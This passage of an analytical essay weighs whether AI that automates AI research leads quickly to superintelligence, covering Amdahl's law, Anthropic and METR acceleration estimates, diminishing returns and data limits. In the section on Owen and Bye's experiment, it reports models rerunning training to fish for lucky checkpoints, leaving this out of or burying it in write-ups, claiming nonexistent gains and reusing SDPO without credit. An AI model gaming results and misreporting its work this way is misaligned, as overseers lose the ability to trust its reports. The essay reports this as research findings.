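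The limitation to narrow targets is the most relevant to the missing abilities, because a researcher who can only optimise a number needs someone else to supply the right one. The other limits mostly affect speed, and companies can loosen them, for instance by having models assign tasks to other models. The Decoder reports that Anthropic says people already make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its research, though that figure depends heavily on what Anthropic counts as a decision.

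### The part of the work that stays slow

Lambert uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to explain the limits on parallel work. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. If AI does 80 days' worth of the work 100 times faster, that part takes 0.8 days, but the other 20 days remain. The project now takes 20.8 days, so it is only about 4.8 times faster.

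| Share of the work done 100 times faster | Speed-up of the whole | Limit if that share took no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | no limit |

Most of the speed-up in the table comes from automating the last few percent of the work. Sceptics usually cite the law to show that partial automation brings modest gains, but a modest effect now is weak evidence about what would happen if AI could do everything. How much AI could shorten the slow 20 days depends on what they consist of. Models might learn to decide what to try next, which a person does now. But if the 20 days are a training run on a fixed number of processors, even a perfect researcher would have to wait or find a smaller experiment that answers the same question.

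Amdahl's law also assumes that every project needs the same mix of work. In practice, people do more of whatever has become cheap, such as testing an idea in code instead of arguing about it. In a July note on Anthropic, METR (2026) allows for this with a standard economic formula, in which research output rises by a factor of M^β. M is the increase in code and β is the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. With eight times as much code and half of the time spent coding,

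8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

so a researcher would get 2.8 times as much done. METR assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If half of it were padding, M would be 4 and the answer would be 2.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI systems do. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July. Claude investigated how people carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

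By this estimate, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

Claude may overrate its own contribution. The 26% figure also doesn't measure how much faster the research went. If Claude did that share instantly and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times. Any larger effect must come mostly from the work that people and Claude do together.

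METR estimated the overall effect and found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. They tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

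The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Salvaggio (2026) also points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was about to sell shares to the public.

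If the estimate is right, AI must be helping individual researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and better algorithms contribute another sixfold, so effective compute grows 24-fold. At twice that speed, it would grow 24², or 576-fold, a year. If compute still grows only fourfold, algorithms have to contribute 144-fold, which means improving about 2.8 times as fast as before (6^2.77 ≈ 144).

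Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments doesn't change, progress rises with the square root of labour. For progress to be 2.77 times as fast, researchers then need to be 2.77², or about 7.7, times as productive. Cotra's own range is four to nine times. She raises her guess to about ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, but stresses that this guess is very uncertain.

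Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, though developers in METR's early trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Under Amdahl's law, a tenfold gain is impossible if more than 10% of a researcher's work gets no faster. Anthropic's figures are compatible with a gain that large, but only if AI now speeds up almost everything its researchers do.

The evidence that AI is accelerating AI research is therefore much stronger than it was at the start of 2026, but it offers less support for the other half of premise 6. Much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where models were already strong. Acceleration confined to those tasks would widen the gap between models' strong and weak abilities.

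### Diminishing returns

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes two opposing effects. Better AI does more research, which leads to even better AI, but researchers make the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work.

In a simple model of this contest, let r be the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency whenever total research effort doubles. Each doubling in efficiency also lets the same computers do twice as much research. The time needed for the next doubling then changes by a factor of

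2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 2, each doubling takes about 29% less time than the last, so progress keeps accelerating. If r is 1, each doubling takes the same time. If r is 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last, so a first doubling that took six months would be followed by doublings of 12 and 24 months.

In September, Naam estimated that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. His data from OpenAI show that AI activity can grow much more than results do. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (Naam, 2026) reports that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments, or about 7% more experiments for each doubling in tokens. The experiments may also have become better or larger, so their number may understate the benefit.

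Naam thinks that running many agents in parallel mostly speeds up work and helps much less with the hardest problems. If a hundred independent agents each have a 1% chance of solving a problem, at least one will solve it 63% of the time, but adding agents doesn't help when each has no chance of solving it.

METR's report challenges Naam, who in September saw no sign of acceleration. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. But a doubling of pace doesn't prove that the loop sustains itself. Proof would require progress to keep speeding up without faster growth in compute or staff.

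Premise 6 doesn't need a loop that strong. With r below 1, progress slows but continues, and growing compute can offset some of the slowdown. Naam's argument is a good reason to doubt that superintelligence will arrive within months of full automation, but a weaker reason to think that AI researchers would never find a way to train a particular missing ability.

### Asking models to invent a method

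Diligent engineering may be enough to supply an ability that is missing because no one has collected the right data, but if today's methods can't produce the ability, someone has to invent a new one. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could invent such methods.

The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 processor-hours each to invent a technique for the later stages of training. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

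By a generous count, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it slowed training so much that it achieved only 15% for the same running time. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, although the model claimed one. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its own.

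Newer models did better, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and abandoned it after several failed experiments. None of the models matched the human result, so they struggled to implement ideas as well as to think of them.

Owen and Bye set a high standard by choosing a method that had worked. Most human researchers would probably also fail to match it with one attempt and the same budget, and one invention is a very small sample. The misleading write-ups may be the more serious problem in practice, since a company can't leave research to models if people have to recheck every result.

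In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole research projects. The agents wrote papers on two questions that human researchers had already investigated but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers, asked to judge the papers, rejected both. A second set of agents, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in the same ways. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the work came from CRUX, a Princeton evaluation project whose members recorded their predictions before the experiment.

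Models do much better when the method is already known. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. This kind of work may be enough for rapid progress. Genewein and colleagues point out that algorithms have become more efficient mainly through many small improvements, and less through rare breakthroughs such as the transformer.

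Lambert's prediction therefore fits these experiments fairly well. But the tests used models from mid-2026, and abilities that seemed absent that summer have already appeared in other areas.

### Practice that a data centre can't provide

Even a brilliant automated researcher might lack the information it needs. Reed argues that automating AI research won't quickly lead to general superintelligence, for these reasons:

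1. A system can get good at most tasks only by practising them.
2. Practice needs data from the task itself, which AI companies mostly don't have.
3. Neither more efficient learning nor simulation can make up for data that don't exist.
4. Most of the data will therefore come only from using AI throughout the economy, which takes time.

The mathematical results of 2026 count against a strict reading of the first step, because models solved problems that nobody had practised. Reed could reply that the models had practised mathematics, since his claim is about whole kinds of work. The experiments on transfer partly support this claim, because training helped most with similar tasks.

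He supports the second step by distinguishing records of a task from writing about it. The web contains a vast amount of computer code, but for most jobs it contains only advice and descriptions. Learning a job from these, he says, is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. He asks how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed, and thinks AI lacks records of most other kinds of work in the same way now.

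He thinks simulation fails partly because researchers couldn't tell whether the practice was working. A model could keep improving on a test of running for president without becoming more electable. Some information also doesn't exist until people act. Customers may not know what they would pay for a new product until someone offers it to them, so no simulator can contain the answer.

One reply is that a much more efficient learner would need very little data. People can become useful in an unfamiliar job within weeks, and automated researchers might find an algorithm that learns even faster. Reed answers that efficiency doesn't help if there are no relevant data. He also doubts that researchers in a data centre could tell good learning algorithms from bad ones without varied real problems to test them on.

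Reed's answer holds for a system that never leaves the data centre, but an efficient learner could be deployed and learn each job while doing it. Deployment would still be necessary, though it might take weeks instead of decades. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games quickly, which is some evidence that this is possible. Companies also already use current models on a large scale, which produces some of the data Reed has in mind, though customers would have to agree to share them.

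Reed's remaining argument is about delay. Suppose a system can learn business strategy from five examples, but it takes three years to find out whether a strategy worked. If it tries five strategies one after another, it needs 15 years. Copies at five companies could try all five at once and share what they learned, but they would still need three years, because better learning doesn't make the results arrive sooner. Automated research could therefore close the gap only slowly where feedback takes years, unless skills from other tasks carry over.

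### New dimensions and new paradigms

Some critics think automated AI researchers would lack a kind of creativity that Toby Ord calls "hyperpolation", which is generalising into a dimension that is absent from the data. For example, if we measure the temperature at points along a straight road, estimating it between two points is interpolation, estimating it beyond the last point is extrapolation, and estimating it in a field beside the road is hyperpolation.

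More measurements along the road don't solve the problem. Let x be the position along the road and y the distance from it, and suppose the data from the road, where y is 0, follow x² perfectly. The formulas x² + y², x² − y² and x² + 7y all fit, but they give different answers in the field. To choose between them, we need something other than this data, such as a reason to expect the pattern to be the same in every direction.

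Scientists sometimes do something similar. The square root of −1 is not on the ordinary number line, and mathematicians made sense of it by adding a second dimension. If general superintelligence needs an idea of this kind, a model that only extends existing patterns might improve today's methods indefinitely without finding it.

The mathematical results of 2026 show that models can go well beyond known answers. They don't clearly show hyperpolation, because the most famous results answered questions that people had already posed in existing terms. A proof that answers an old question could still contain a new idea, but the idea would be hard to recognise as new. In the road example we know which dimension is missing, but nobody can list the dimensions of the mathematical literature, so two experts could disagree about whether a construction is new or an unusual combination of familiar parts.

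Commenters on Scott Alexander's essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, had a similar disagreement. One thought that language models are systematically bad at such jumps and that scaling won't fix this. Another replied that people are bad at them too, so the weakness alone doesn't show that current methods are insufficient.

According to readers' summaries, Alexander argues in his essay that needing a new paradigm wouldn't delay AI for long. Companies concentrate on scaling because it works. If it stopped working, they would all turn their researchers to finding something else, and they would probably find a new paradigm if there is one. This is a good reply to people who infer that superintelligence is far away because language models lack an ingredient. Even if they are right about the missing ingredient, it could still be found in a few years.

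One commenter objects that reinforcement learning can't turn a system that learned by imitating text into one that keeps learning throughout its life, so developers would have to start again with a different design. That would make the search harder, but it is the kind of search Alexander has in mind. Another suggests that companies have had little reason to build such a system because they replace their models every few months, and each replacement would lose whatever the old model had learned on the job. If so, the lack of such a system is weak evidence of how hard it would be to build.

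Even a large search would take an unpredictable amount of time. Companies could also have less money for it just when they needed it, because investors might stop funding enormous computing budgets if scaling no longer brought results. Automated researchers would make the search cheaper, but in tests so far they have been much better at carrying out known methods than at inventing new ones.
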